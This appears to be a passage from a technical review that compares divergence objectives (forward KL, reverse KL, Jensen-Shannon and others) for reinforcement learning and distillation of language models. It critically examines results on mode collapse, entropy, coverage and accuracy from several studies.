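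The comparison with the two variety-preserving methods is also uneven. They sampled 32 proofs for each of 16 problems per update, instead of four proofs for each of 128 problems, and had a small KL penalty. Pass@k training also used half the learning rate of the other methods, which may help explain why its precision barely changed.

The base model's premise entropy of 4.14 is equivalent to an even choice among about 63 premises. The equivalent number is about 48 for α = 0.25 and about 13 for α = 0.999. Across the models, more varied premises are associated with higher coverage (pass@256) and lower pass@1. On one problem that Kruszewski and colleagues examined closely, the model trained with GRPO wrote the same proof 16 times.

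### Which problems became easier or harder

Averages don't show which problems the training affects, so Kruszewski and colleagues sorted the problems by how often a model solved them. A problem is easy if at least 80% of the model's proofs are correct, medium if 20% to 80% are, and hard if less than 20% are. *Distribution Matching Prevents Mode Collapse in Training Reasoning Models* (2026), their summary of the work, adds a fourth class, "unsolvable", for problems with no correct proof in 256 attempts.

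GRPO without a penalty and α-DPG at 0.999 had similar effects. Many medium and hard problems became easy, but others, mostly hard ones, became unsolvable. The coverage figures imply a net loss of 11 problems for GRPO and 10 for α = 0.999. With α = 0.25, or with GRPO and a strong penalty, fewer problems became easy, but only three became unsolvable.

If α = 0.25 lost three problems and still finished four ahead of the base model, it must have gained seven. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about a third of the time. The label "unsolvable" also depends partly on chance, because a model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts on average has a 37% chance of failing all 256. Low α clearly avoids most of the losses seen under reward maximisation, but the data do not establish that it can solve problems the base model cannot.

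Kruszewski and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one task and one base model, and they leave other tasks, such as writing code, to future work. They attribute the loss of diversity to the divergence rather than the target, but other researchers dispute this.

### Matching within groups of answers

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, take a different route to forward KL, which they call DMPO (distribution-matching policy optimisation). *Enhancing Reasoning for Diffusion LLMs via Distribution Matching Policy Optimization* uses the same name for a different method. DMPO samples a group of G = 8 answers to a prompt and compares two distributions over just those eight:

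pᵢ = exp(rᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ/τ) and qᵢ = exp(φᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(φⱼ).

Here rᵢ is the reward of answer i, τ is a temperature that plays the role of β, and φᵢ is the answer's average log-probability per token under the policy. The training loss is the GRPO loss plus a constant λ times the mean of (pᵢ − qᵢ)².

DMPO thus minimises a squared error rather than the forward KL. Li and colleagues chose the squared error for stability, because the forward KL gradient contains the ratio pᵢ/qᵢ, which can become very large. But that ratio multiplies the gradient of qᵢ, which is proportional to qᵢ, so qᵢ cancels and the forward KL update to φᵢ is pᵢ − qᵢ, which never exceeds 1. The squared error adds a factor of qᵢ to this update, which weakens it for neglected answers, where qᵢ is small. Those are the answers that forward KL is supposed to protect.

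DMPO's group distributions also differ from those f-DPG compares. The target does not include the base model. DMPO also does not divide by the policy's probability, so an answer that the policy repeats five times counts five times. Answers missing from the group have no influence, and Li and colleagues note that the method cannot recover if none of the sampled answers is valid.

Because log-probabilities are averaged over tokens, even a very large difference in the policy's probabilities barely changes the shares q. If two answers of 400 tokens have average log-probabilities of −0.3 and −0.4, the policy is about 10¹⁷ times more likely to write the first, but their shares are in a ratio of only 1.1 to 1. At the temperature of 1/15 that Li and colleagues used, a reward advantage of 0.1 requires a ratio of 4.5 to 1, which the policy could reach only by making the better answer e⁶⁰⁰ times more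 likely. The matching term therefore keeps pushing the policy towards the best answer in the group, and restrains concentration only among answers with nearly equal rewards. This may explain why the policy's entropy was lower under DMPO than under GRPO, which Li and colleagues interpret as "structured diversity".

The DMPO experiments used Qwen2.5 models with about 7 billion parameters. The main tasks were optimisation problems such as finding a short tour through a set of cities. The quality ratio compares a model's solution with that of a conventional solver and counts invalid solutions as zero.

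| Test | GRPO | DMPO |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation problems with images, quality ratio (%) | 38.4 | 43.1 |
| Optimisation problems in text, quality ratio (%) | 40.1 | 43.9 |
| Six mathematics benchmarks, average (%) | 42.5 | 44.5 |
| Seven visual reasoning benchmarks, average (%) | 36.8 | 37.1 |

With 16 attempts per problem, DMPO reached a quality ratio of 58.3% and GRPO 51.9%, while both found a valid solution almost every time. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that DMPO keeps a wider range of good solutions. The evidence is indirect, because a model whose typical solution is better would also tend to produce a better best solution in 16 attempts.

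The results for variants of DMPO make it hard to attribute its gains to coverage. On the problems with images, the matching term without the GRPO loss reached 38.5%, and a version with Jensen-Shannon in place of the squared error reached 38.6%, both practically the same as GRPO alone. Temperature also mattered, with a quality ratio of 43.2% at τ = 1/10 but 38.2% at τ = 1/20, which is no better than GRPO. The main text recommends temperatures of 0.8 to 1.2, which would make the target much flatter and are more than ten times the value of 1/15 listed for the experiments. DMPO improved on GRPO in these tests, but the results do not show what forward KL itself would have achieved.

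## Head-to-head comparisons on language models

Go and colleagues made the first systematic comparison of the four main divergences when they introduced f-DPG. They trained small language models on thirteen tasks and found that Jensen-Shannon (JS) did best overall. Forward KL often did worst, even when success was measured by forward KL. Three years later, Kulkarni and colleagues trained a larger model to divide its answers among categories in set proportions, and both KL divergences usually beat JS on that task.

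### Thirteen tasks and four objectives

| Task | Number of targets | Kind of target | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | 1 | Scalar | GPT-2 |
| Required words | 8 (four words, two targets each) | Binary and scalar | GPT-2 |
| Gender balance and science | 1 | Distributional | GPT-2 trained on biographies |
| Regard for religious groups | 1 | Distributional | GPT-2 |
| Factual summaries | 1 | Binary, for each article | T5-small |
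| Compilable code | 1 | Binary, for each prompt | GPT-Neo-125M |

GPT-2 here is the smallest version, with 117 million parameters. Its texts had at most 40 tokens, or about two sentences, while summaries and code could have up to 128 tokens.

Go and colleagues ran KL-DPG, TV-DPG and JS-DPG on every target, and RKL-DPG only on targets that exclude no texts. In each run they tracked all four divergences from the target, the KL divergence from the base model, the success rate or score, the entropy of the output and the standard deviation of the rewards in a batch. With few exceptions, the same one or two methods were best on every divergence, including those that other methods minimise directly.

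### Sentiment and required words

In the sentiment task, a classifier gave each text a probability φ(x) of being positive. The reward was log φ(x) with β = 0.1, so the target was a(x) φ(x)¹⁰. A text with φ = 0.9 keeps 35% of its weight, and one with φ = 0.5 keeps only 0.1%. Since the target is defined by a scalar reward, RKL-DPG is ordinary RLHF here.

RKL-DPG reached the highest average sentiment score and by far the lowest reverse KL, but it did not reduce the other three divergences. The other three methods reduced all four divergences, and JS-DPG did best overall. The table describes the trained models' texts and includes the results for required words. Self-BLEU-5 measures how many word sequences the samples share, so a high value means little variety. Perplexity measures how improbable the texts are under a separate language model, so a low value suggests fluency.

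| | KL-DPG | TV-DPG | JS-DPG | RKL-DPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment: entropy | 159.1 | 157.6 | 158.0 | 151.0 |
| Sentiment: Self-BLEU-5 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Sentiment: perplexity | 58.9 | 59.5 | 59.7 | 53.2 |
| Required words: success rate | 45% | 60% | 66% | 60% |
| Required words: Self-BLEU-5 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Required words: perplexity | 90.6 | 80.5 | 79.5 | 79.5 |

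On sentiment, RKL-DPG produced more fluent but less varied texts, as expected from a policy that covers only part of its target distribution. The entropies are too large to be averages per token, so they must refer to whole texts. If they are in nats, a drop of 7 corresponds to about 1,100 times fewer equally likely texts. However, each entropy has a spread of 8 to 10, which is larger than the drop. Self-BLEU-5 is better evidence because its spread is only 0.01.

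None of the four methods came close to the sentiment target, with total variation staying above 0.4 for all of them. In the paper's printed samples, all six texts from RKL-DPG have a φ of 1.00, but three of the six from JS-DPG have a φ of 0.06 or less, which makes them practically impossible under the target. JS-DPG had the better overall fit but still produced many texts that a user would count as failures.

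When the target required certain words, KL-DPG ended further from it than every other method, even as measured by forward KL, the divergence it minimizes. Go and colleagues attribute this to the high variance of its rewards. RKL-DPG again had lower entropy than the others, but the samples were about equally varied for all four methods.

The success rates separate KL-DPG from the other three methods but hardly separate those three, whose spreads are between 0.12 and 0.20. The rates are also averages over the four words, and the figure for RKL-DPG can only come from the scalar targets. Under those targets, even a perfect policy would sometimes omit the required word. If β was 0.1, as in the sentiment task, such a policy would include the word in 65% of texts on average. A success rate of 60% is therefore close to a perfect policy's rate under the scalar targets, while 45% is too low for either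 kind of target.

### Distributional targets, summaries and code

"Regard" is a classifier's score for how respectfully a sentence treats a group of people. GPT-2's sentences about Muslims averaged 0.385 and those about Christians 0.568, so the target average for Muslims was also 0.568. Training raised the ratio of the Muslim score to the Christian score from 0.68 to 0.80 on average, a little under two fifths of the way to equal scores.

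The base model was already close to this target, with both KL divergences below 0.1 at the start. TV-DPG did poorly here, even with large batches of 2,048 texts, because its rewards do not shrink near the target. This is the only task on which the paper singles out TV-DPG as weak.

The gender task repeated an experiment by Khalifa and colleagues. Half of the generated biographies had to contain more female than male pronouns, and all had to contain a word from a list about science. All three alternatives beat KL-DPG, which Khalifa and colleagues had used. RKL-DPG was best and came closest to the science requirement, but its entropy was lower. This task is the clearest exception to JS-DPG's overall lead.

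The last two tasks gave each prompt its own target. A summary passed if it named at least four people, places or other entities and all of them occurred in the article. Training raised the share of such entities. The summaries also overlapped more with human-written ones, which the training had not used. In the code task, the model had to complete a Python function given its first line. A completion passed if Python could execute the definition without an error. This mostly tests syntax, since defining a function does not run the code inside it. After training, more functions compiled, and they broke fewer of Python's style rules. In both tasks JS-DPG came closer to the target than KL-DPG.

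### Ablations and larger models

GPT-2 probably can't represent most of these targets exactly, which could have affected the ranking. Go and colleagues therefore also tested a target that it can represent exactly. They started with a copy of GPT-2 fine-tuned on film reviews and trained it to match the original GPT-2. Both models have the same architecture, so the copy would match the target exactly if it recovered the original's parameters.

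Over three runs with different random seeds, RKL-DPG, TV-DPG and JS-DPG made quick and steady progress. KL-DPG lagged far behind, and its total variation from the target grew. The problem is estimating the forward KL gradient from the policy's own texts, not the divergence itself, because the original GPT-2 is easy to sample from, and ordinary supervised training on its samples would minimise the same forward KL without extreme rewards.

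RKL-DPG's entropy dropped sharply at first and then recovered, as one would expect of a flexible policy that temporarily fails to cover part of its target. The paper also found that GPT-2 lost its modest ability to summarise news articles after the extra training on film reviews, and that f-DPG largely restored this ability without using any summaries.

Three more ablations trained models to generate text containing the word "amazing", using a scalar target. Baselines helped RKL-DPG most, and larger batches did not solve KL-DPG's problems. At the start of training, even a batch of 2,048 texts contains only about two with "amazing" and has a 13% chance of containing none.

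The last ablation compared the running estimate of Z with the true value, which is about 23 if β is 0.1. In the first batch of 258, each text with the word contributes about 22,000 and every other text contributes 1, so the first estimate equals 1 in 77% of runs and is at least 86 in the rest. The trained models were no worse for this, so early errors in Z seem harmless when the policy is still far from its target.

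Go and colleagues repeated the sentiment task with larger versions of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. The sentiment score rose steadily with size, and the four methods ranked largely the same on both score and entropy. They take the smooth trend as a sign that the findings will hold for even larger models. But the test covers a 13-fold range of sizes on a single task, and score and entropy alone do not show which model is closest to the target.

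### Jensen-Shannon as a default

Go and colleagues conclude from these results that no divergence is best for every target. They still call JS a "reasonable default choice", because it was never far behind and was always on the Pareto frontier between success and entropy, with RKL-DPG and KL-DPG at the two extremes. But being on the frontier is a weak requirement, because with four methods and two unrelated measures, each method would be there about half of the time by chance.

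There is good evidence that JS-DPG beats KL-DPG in this setting. The learning rate and other settings were tuned once, on KL-DPG, and reused for the other three methods, so JS-DPG did better even though the setup favored KL-DPG. The order of those three methods is less certain, because separate tuning might have improved any of them.

The version of forward KL that performed worse also lacked two safeguards. The published algorithm does not clip rewards, and it samples from the current policy instead of the more stable sampling model that Khalifa and colleagues used. Adam's scaling adds to the problem, because one huge reward also shrinks the updates after it. When Kruszewski and colleagues clipped the rewards in the Lean experiment, forward KL improved both precision and coverage.

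Another weakness is that the paper measures divergences by importance sampling. It estimates forward KL by averaging (p/π) log(p/π) over texts sampled from the policy, which omits whatever the policy does not produce. Suppose that film and hotel reviews should each make up half of the output, but hotel reviews make up only a millionth of it. The true forward KL is 6.2. A batch of 2,048 texts would almost certainly contain no hotel reviews, and the estimate would then be −0.35, which is impossible for a divergence. If Z were estimated from the same batch, the estimate would be 0, which would indicate a perfect match.

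Such estimates make collapsed policies look better than they are. RKL-DPG's poor forward KL on sentiment is credible because the bias worked in its favour, but a narrow lead for JS-DPG over TV-DPG is less reliable. The success rates do not have this problem because they only require counting.

Text length may matter more than model size. For long texts, a few huge ratios p/π can account for most of the average of 1, while nearly all samples have ratios close to zero. JS then gives almost the same reward at a ratio of 0.01 (−0.68) as at 0.0001 (−0.69), whereas reverse KL gives −4.6 and −9.2. The experiments used 40 tokens, so they cannot show how much this would hurt JS on longer texts.

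*LAD* (Li and Li, 2026) provides some evidence from longer texts. Li and Li trained Qwen2.5-7B, which is about 60 times as large as the small GPT-2, to solve mathematics problems. The target distribution is that of the model that generated the current samples, multiplied by exp(A/η), where A measures how much better an answer is than the others in its group and η is a constant. Total variation, Hellinger and JS generally gave higher accuracy than forward KL, reverse KL and the Jeffreys divergence, which is the sum of the two KLs. The model averaged 40.1% on six benchmarks with JS and 37.3% with GRPO.

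Li and Li attribute the ranking to total variation, Hellinger and JS being "strict" divergences, which force an exact match at their minimum, but both KL divergences are also zero only for an exact match. A likelier reason these three did well is that they limit the penalties and dampen the large rewards, while none of the other three does both. The experiment supports JS as a stable training signal. It does not test how well JS matches a fixed target, because the target moves whenever the sampling model is updated, and the comparison measured accuracy rather than distance.

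JS does not always perform best on larger models. In *f-PO*, Han, Jiang and colleagues (2024) trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on fixed pairs of better and worse answers, and an alpha-divergence gave the most competitive results.

### MaD-RL: matching the proportions of categories

Kulkarni and colleagues at Meta compared rewards based on forward KL, reverse KL and JS with a fourth that minimises squared error, calculated as a category's target share minus its actual share. They used Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Every task had five categories and two targets. The uniform target gave each category a fifth of the output, and the peaked target gave three categories a third each and excluded the other two.

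For reverse KL, the excluded categories are given a small target share ε instead of zero, so their reward is log(ε/π), where π is the category's share of the group. For a category that makes up a fifth of the output, the reward is −5.3 at ε = 0.001 and −12.2 at ε = 0.000001, so the strength of the penalty depends on the arbitrary choice of ε. The same category would receive −1 under forward KL and −0.35 under JS.

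The first task isolates distribution matching. Each prompt asks for one of five equally correct answers, such as the name of an ocean. Training used groups of 32 answers, with three random seeds for each combination. The table gives the results on new topics when the prompt listed the five options. Answers outside the list are invalid and are excluded from the divergence.

| Training reward | Uniform: JS divergence | Uniform: invalid | Peaked: JS divergence | Peaked: invalid |
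|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.047 | 1.9% | 0.147 | 3.1% |
| Reverse KL | 0.050 | 1.4% | 0.185 | 4.0% |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.072 | 0.6% | 0.191 | 1.0% |
| Squared error | 0.090 | 0.7% | 0.200 | 0.8% |

Training with forward KL gave the closest fit to both targets on all four divergences, including JS divergence, where it beat JS training. The same was true when the prompt did not list the options, although all the fits were then much worse and 10% to 24% of the answers were invalid.

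JS had fewer invalid answers than either KL, and Kulkarni and colleagues call it the best compromise between fit and validity, although JS and forward KL both lie on the Pareto frontier in all four combinations of target and prompt. The difference in validity may come from the scale of the rewards. Invalid answers receive a fixed penalty, and GRPO divides all rewards by their standard deviation in the group, so this penalty has less effect with the larger KL rewards.

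All the rewards generalised poorly to new topics. With the peaked target and listed options, training with the forward KL reward gave a JS divergence of 0.020 on the training topics but 0.147 on new ones. This gap is larger than any difference between the rewards in the table.

Forward KL's success is consistent with the explanation for its failure in f-DPG. A category that should make up a fifth of the output but appears only once in a group of 32 receives a forward KL reward of 5.4. In the required-word tasks, the first outputs to contain the word received rewards between 1,000 and 125,000. With five categories and large groups, forward KL still strongly corrects for neglected outputs but avoids most of the variance.

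The other tasks also rewarded correctness. The model had to solve problems from GSM8K (school mathematics) or MATH (competition mathematics) in one of five human languages, or from CodeContests in one of five programming languages. The prompt did not specify a language, and by default the model almost always used English or Python, so it first received supervised training on correct solutions in all five languages. The reward was a weighted sum of correctness and the distribution reward, with 10%, 20%, 30% or 45% of the weight on the distribution reward. Each group had 16 answers.

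The table averages the results over these four weights and three seeds. It shows the JS divergence from the target in thousandths.

| Training reward | GSM8K, uniform | MATH, uniform | CodeContests, uniform | GSM8K, peaked | MATH, peaked | CodeContests, peaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 4.1 | 6.4 | 8.0 | 21.0 | 12.7 | 16.5 |
| Reverse KL | 3.0 | 6.9 | 14.3 | 7.4 | 7.5 | 6.1 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 10.0 | 7.7 | 32.8 | 39.9 | 13.1 | 28.7 |
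| Squared error | 13.0 | 5.8 | 34.5 | 43.6 | 27.9 | 116.5 |

Reverse KL is clearly best for the peaked targets, perhaps because it penalises excluded categories most. Ranked by median instead of average, it is best in five of the six columns, and forward KL is best in the other, CodeContests with the uniform target. The differences on MATH with the uniform target are too small to rank the methods. JS is worse than both KL divergences in every column.

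Part of this deficit comes from the weighting. Kulkarni and colleagues keep the factor ½ in the JS divergence, so near the target a JS reward is only a quarter as large as a KL reward for the same error. The correctness reward is 0 or 1 in every case, so the same nominal weight gives JS much less influence. JS at a weight of 45% is roughly comparable to KL at 17%. Compared with the KL runs at 20%, JS at 45% still trails reverse KL in all six columns, but it beats forward KL on MATH and CodeContests with the peaked target. Kulkarni and colleagues note that the weight affects the fit about as much as the choice of divergence.

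Controlling the proportions of languages reduced accuracy. Models trained on correctness alone solved 86.7% of GSM8K problems, 46.7% of MATH and 37.9% of CodeContests, but their answers drifted towards Chinese, Spanish and Python respectively. Median accuracy with a distribution reward was 1.2 to 8.5 percentage points lower, depending on the task and divergence. Some of this loss is unavoidable when the target moves answers into languages the model is weaker in.

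In some runs, a required category also falls below 2% of the output. At 2%, a group of 16 answers has a 72% chance of not containing the category, in which case the category cannot be rewarded under any divergence. If all 16 answers use the same language, their distribution rewards cancel and only correctness affects the update.

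## Distillation: the same choice without a sampled reward

In distillation, one language model (the student) learns to imitate another, usually larger one (the teacher). Here the teacher is the target p and the student is the policy π. Unlike a target that only scores finished texts, the teacher gives a probability for every possible next token. The trainer can therefore compute the divergence between the two models exactly at each position, instead of estimating it from one reward per text.

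This removes most of the noise that held forward KL back in f-DPG. At a single position, the gradients with respect to the student's logit for token v are:

- forward KL: π(v) − p(v)
- reverse KL: π(v) [log(π(v)/p(v)) − KL(π‖p)]

These are the expected updates, with the sign reversed, from the earlier example with four texts. Forward KL needed a batch of about 91 there, but if the texts were tokens, running each model once would give the exact update. The forward KL gradient always lies between −1 and 1. The reverse KL gradient is still unbounded and nearly vanishes for tokens that the student has almost stopped producing.

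The full sum can take a lot of storage. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) calculate that storing a teacher's probabilities for C4, a large collection of web text, would take about 260 petabytes. Keeping only the 128 most likely tokens at each position raised the student's loss by 0.11 nats per token, but mixing in ordinary training on the text removed nearly all of this increase. Other trainers compare the models on one sampled token per position, which brings back some of the noise.

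### Token-level and whole-text divergences

The log-probability of a text is a sum over its tokens, so the KL divergence between two distributions over texts is also a sum:

KL(p‖π) = E_p[ Σ KL(p(·|s)‖π(·|s)) ]

KL(π‖p) = E_π[ Σ KL(π(·|s)‖p(·|s)) ]

Here s is a prefix (the prompt and the tokens written so far), and each sum runs over the prefixes of one text. Whole-text forward KL compares the models on the teacher's texts, and whole-text reverse KL compares them on the student's. But at the token level, either divergence can be computed on the teacher's texts (off-policy distillation) or the student's (on-policy distillation), which gives four methods.

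MiniLLM (2024), by Yuxian Gu and colleagues, minimises the reverse KL over whole texts. Generalised knowledge distillation (GKD, 2024), by Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues, lets the trainer choose the divergence and the source of the training texts separately.

Token-level reverse KL on the student's texts has the same value as whole-text reverse KL, but most implementations compute a different gradient because they treat the sampled texts as fixed. Tang and Munos described the same omission for the RLHF penalty. Zucchet and Linderman explain that treating the texts as fixed biases the gradient but greatly reduces its noise.

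With one teacher that the student can match perfectly, both versions have the same solution. With several teachers the solutions can differ, as a theorem in *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) implies. Suppose two equally weighted teachers each start with token A half of the time and token B otherwise. After A, their probabilities are identical. After B, one writes C 90% of the time and D 10%, and the other does the opposite. Matching token by token with reverse KL gives A and B 50% each. The whole-text solution is proportional to the geometric mean of the teachers' probabilities. Summed over the possible continuations, this mean is 1 after A and 0.6 after B, so the solution starts with A 62.5% of the time and gives less probability to the texts on which the teachers disagree.

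### How the divergence changes the student's entropy

Zucchet and Linderman prove that when training with forward KL has converged,

H(π) = H(p) + KL(p‖π),

where H is the entropy of the next-token distribution and all three terms are averages over the training prefixes. A student that cannot match its teacher is thus less certain than the teacher, by exactly the divergence that remains.

The proof multiplies all the student's logits z by 1 + ε. A language model can do this by rescaling its last layer, so at convergence this must leave the loss the same to first order. The derivative of the loss with respect to ε is E_π[z] − E_p[z], so this difference must average zero over the prefixes. Since log π(v) is z(v) minus a constant, −log π has the same average whether the tokens come from the student or the teacher. The first average is the student's entropy, and the second is the cross-entropy,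 H(p) + KL(p‖π).

Reverse KL has no such identity, and minimizing it can raise or lower entropy. Suppose a student cannot distinguish two prefixes and so must give both the same next-token distribution. The table shows the best student for each of two teachers, with entropies in brackets.

| Teacher after prefix 1 | Teacher after prefix 2 | Best student, forward KL | Best student, reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
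| 0.495, 0.495, 0.01 (0.74) | 0.495, 0.01, 0.495 (0.74) | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 (1.04) | 0.78, 0.11, 0.11 (0.68) |
| 0.9, 0.1 (0.33) | 0.1, 0.9 (0.33) | 0.5, 0.5 (0.69) | 0.5, 0.5 (0.69) |

In the first row, minimizing reverse KL concentrates the student on the one token that suits both prefixes, so its entropy falls below the teacher's. The second row has no such token. Reverse KL equals E_π[−log p] − H(π), and the average of −log p over the two prefixes is the same for both tokens. Only the entropy term then affects the choice between them, so the student spreads its probability across both.

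Zucchet and Linderman found the same pattern in a simulation with 64 tokens. Each prefix was a random vector of 128 numbers, which the student multiplied by a single weight matrix to get its logits. This student can fit only a limited number of prefixes. Forward KL always made the student's entropy higher than the teacher's. Reverse KL usually made it lower, but made it higher when there were too many prefixes or the teacher's distributions were too flat.

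They also tried the generalised Jensen-Shannon family,

JS_λ = λ KL(p‖m) + (1 − λ) KL(π‖m), with m = λp + (1 − λ)π.

Ordinary JS has λ = ½. After rescaling, the family approaches forward KL as λ goes to 0 and reverse KL as λ goes to 1. Early in training, the student's entropy fell smoothly as λ increased. At convergence, it instead dropped abruptly at a certain λ, which was higher for harder tasks. So with long enough training, an intermediate divergence may not give an intermediate entropy.

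The identity also applies to ordinary pretraining, which minimises forward KL to the distribution of the training text. It implies that a model's average entropy equals its loss. This held closely for four OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and eight Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion. After supervised fine-tuning, it held for the OLMo 2 models on the fine-tuning data but no longer on the pretraining data. This was expected, because the proof covers only the data on which training has converged.

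### Is it reverse KL or the student's own texts?

On-policy distillation with reverse KL often produces students whose outputs vary little. Jin, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, found that next-token entropy was at least 1 at 18.5% of the teacher's tokens but only 6.8% of the student's. Reverse KL or training on the student's own texts could explain this difference.

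Zucchet and Linderman used twelve training runs to separate the effect of the divergence from the effect of the text source. The teachers were Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the student was always Qwen3-0.6B-Base. For each teacher, they tested forward and reverse KL both on mathematics solutions that the teacher had written before training and on new solutions that the student wrote at every step. They computed both divergences over the full vocabulary, and each run had 800 updates of 32 problems each.

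No prompt format suited both the student and the teachers. The chat format reduced the base student's accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 42.9% to 14.9%, but without it the teachers hardly ever stopped writing. Teaching the student the format first would have meant training it on teacher texts, which amounts to forward KL distillation, one of the four methods being compared. Zucchet and Linderman instead dropped the chat format and cut each teacher solution after its first final answer. They discarded the roughly one third of solutions that had no final answer within 4,096 tokens, so the remaining texts over-represent problems with short solutions.

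Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it, for every teacher and both sources of text. Measured on the student's own solutions, entropy was higher after on-policy training than after off-policy training, but this effect was two to three times smaller than that of the divergence. The low entropy of on-policy distillation therefore comes from token-level reverse KL, even though training on the student's own texts slightly raises entropy. Zucchet and Linderman also measured entropy on fixed teacher solutions, because entropy can change when the student starts to write different texts. Forward KL again raised it and reverse KL lowered it.

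Each combination had only one run, but the direction was the same for all three teachers. Zucchet and Linderman largely followed the settings of Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2026), whose *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* had reached a similar conclusion with three runs per combination.

The source of the texts matters more for accuracy, at least under reverse KL. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, generated training texts from various blends of the teacher and the student. On an arithmetic puzzle, forward KL's accuracy stayed above 80% and varied by 5.2 points at the lower of two learning rates. Reverse KL's accuracy varied widely, and at that rate it was best on texts close to the student's own. In another test, the teacher was told to reason in Spanish. Reverse KL on the student's texts largely left the student writing English, while the other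 three combinations of divergence and text source switched it almost entirely to Spanish. This is probably because the teacher still gives English continuations a high probability after an English beginning, so the student can settle on those under reverse KL.

The loss of entropy can build up in self-distillation, where the teacher is a copy of the student that also sees extra information, such as a correct solution. This information makes the teacher more certain, the student learns to imitate the teacher, and the next teacher is a copy of that more certain student. When Zucchet and Linderman trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way on chemistry questions, entropy collapsed under reverse KL but not under ordinary JS with a slowly changing teacher. They also note that one self-distillation paper reports using reverse KL although its code uses forward KL.

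### Accuracy, coverage and measures of success

Studies disagree about whether forward or reverse KL produces the better student, partly because they measure different things. Busbridge and colleagues measured how well a student with 546 million parameters predicted web text after learning from a teacher with 1.82 billion. Luong, Tran and Chen (2026), in *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation*, measured overlap with reference answers, using ROUGE-L. The other studies in the table counted correct answers. The row for Zhao and colleagues shows results with their 4-billion-parameter teacher and training on the first 128 tokens of each of the student's texts.

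| Study | Student | Measure | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busbridge and colleagues | 546M | Cross-entropy on web text (lower is better) | 2.42 | 2.70 |
| Luong and colleagues | GPT-2, 120M | ROUGE-L | 16.66 | 19.34 |
| Luong and colleagues | OPT, 1.3B | ROUGE-L | 20.91 | 21.07 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen3-0.6B | MATH500: accuracy; pass@3 | 34.3%; 55.6% | 42.7%; 55.3% |
| Jin and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B | MATH500: accuracy; pass@8 | 67.2%; 85.0% | 67.8%; 84.8% |
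| Piskorz and colleagues | Llama 3.2, 1B | Accuracy, average of three tasks | 71–73% | 35–72% |

The 0.28-nat gap in the first row is large, equivalent to a perplexity of 15 instead of 11. But cross-entropy on web text is a forward KL plus a constant, so it penalises overconfidence just as forward KL training does. The result is good evidence for forward KL if the student has to predict text, but it does not show which student writes better answers.

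ROUGE-L has the opposite bias. Luong and colleagues sampled answers at temperature 1, so a student with high entropy often picked unlikely tokens, even if its most likely answer was good. Reverse KL raised the student's average confidence from 0.75 to 0.91 but lowered the share of distinct word pairs in its answers from 0.755 to 0.600. Reverse KL's lead in ROUGE-L also shrank with larger students, from 2.7 points at 120 million parameters to 1.0 at 340 million and 0.2 at 1.3 billion.

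The twelve runs by Zucchet and Linderman suggest that temperature matters for accuracy too. At temperature 1, forward KL made the student worse than the base model on MATH500. At temperature 0.6, with a higher length limit, all twelve students scored between 43.0% and 46.3%, above the base model's 42.9%.

Temperature cannot explain the whole difference, because Zhao and colleagues also tested at 0.6 and reverse KL still improved accuracy by 2.45 points on average. Its advantage disappeared when they counted a problem as solved if any of several answers was correct. When training used up to 4,096 tokens, entropy nearly collapsed under reverse KL, and many answers ran to the length limit. Reinforcement learning then reduced the accuracy of one of these reverse KL students from about 45% to 36%, while its forward KL counterpart rose from about 40% to 45%.

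The results of Piskorz and colleagues seem harder to reconcile with these, since forward KL did at least as well as reverse KL on accuracy. The learning rate is a likely cause. Piskorz and colleagues used rates 20 and 100 times higher than Zhao and colleagues did, and reverse KL's unbounded gradients make large steps risky. In self-distillation on school mathematics, Zucchet and Linderman found that reverse KL already did worse than the base model at the lower of these two rates, while divergences closer to forward KL tolerated a rate three times higher. The models, tasks and number of updates also differed, so the learning rate may not be the only cause. The studies agree better on coverage. Where both divergences had similar accuracy on the arithmetic puzzle, Piskorz and colleagues found a higher pass@10 with forward KL.

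Implementation details can also make a comparison between divergences misleading. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports higher scores and entropy with forward KL than with reverse KL on science questions. But its reverse KL version differentiates the low-noise estimate that Tang and Munos warn about, which gives the gradient of forward KL. The experiment therefore probably compared a precise version of forward KL with a noisy one.

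### Repairing reverse KL

Under forward KL, a token has no gradient if the student already gives it the right probability. Under reverse KL, its gradient is −π(v) KL(π‖p), so training keeps raising its logit as long as other tokens are wrong. Luong and colleagues blame this effect for overconfidence. They split the reverse KL into two parts, where m is the token in the training text:

KL(π‖p) = KL(m against all other tokens) + (1 − π(m)) KL(among the other tokens).

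The student can shrink the second part by raising π(m), without learning anything about the other tokens. Luong and colleagues therefore replace the factor 1 − π(m) with a constant. This raised the average ROUGE-L from 19.34 to 20.83 for the small GPT-2 and from 21.07 to 23.11 for OPT. Variety, measured by the share of distinct word pairs, rose only from 0.60 to 0.62.

Jin and colleagues keep reverse KL but add forward KL wherever the teacher's entropy exceeds 0.8, which happens at 15% to 20% of tokens. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, pass@8 rose by 1.4 points for a student with 0.6 billion parameters, 2.4 for one with 1.7 billion and 5.1 for one with 4 billion. A bonus for high entropy kept the 1.7-billion-parameter student's entropy about as high but gave lower accuracy, so the student also needs to learn to which alternatives the teacher assigns substantial probability. Part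 of the gain may come from lower noise, because Jin and colleagues computed forward KL over the teacher's 16 most likely tokens but reverse KL from a single sampled token.

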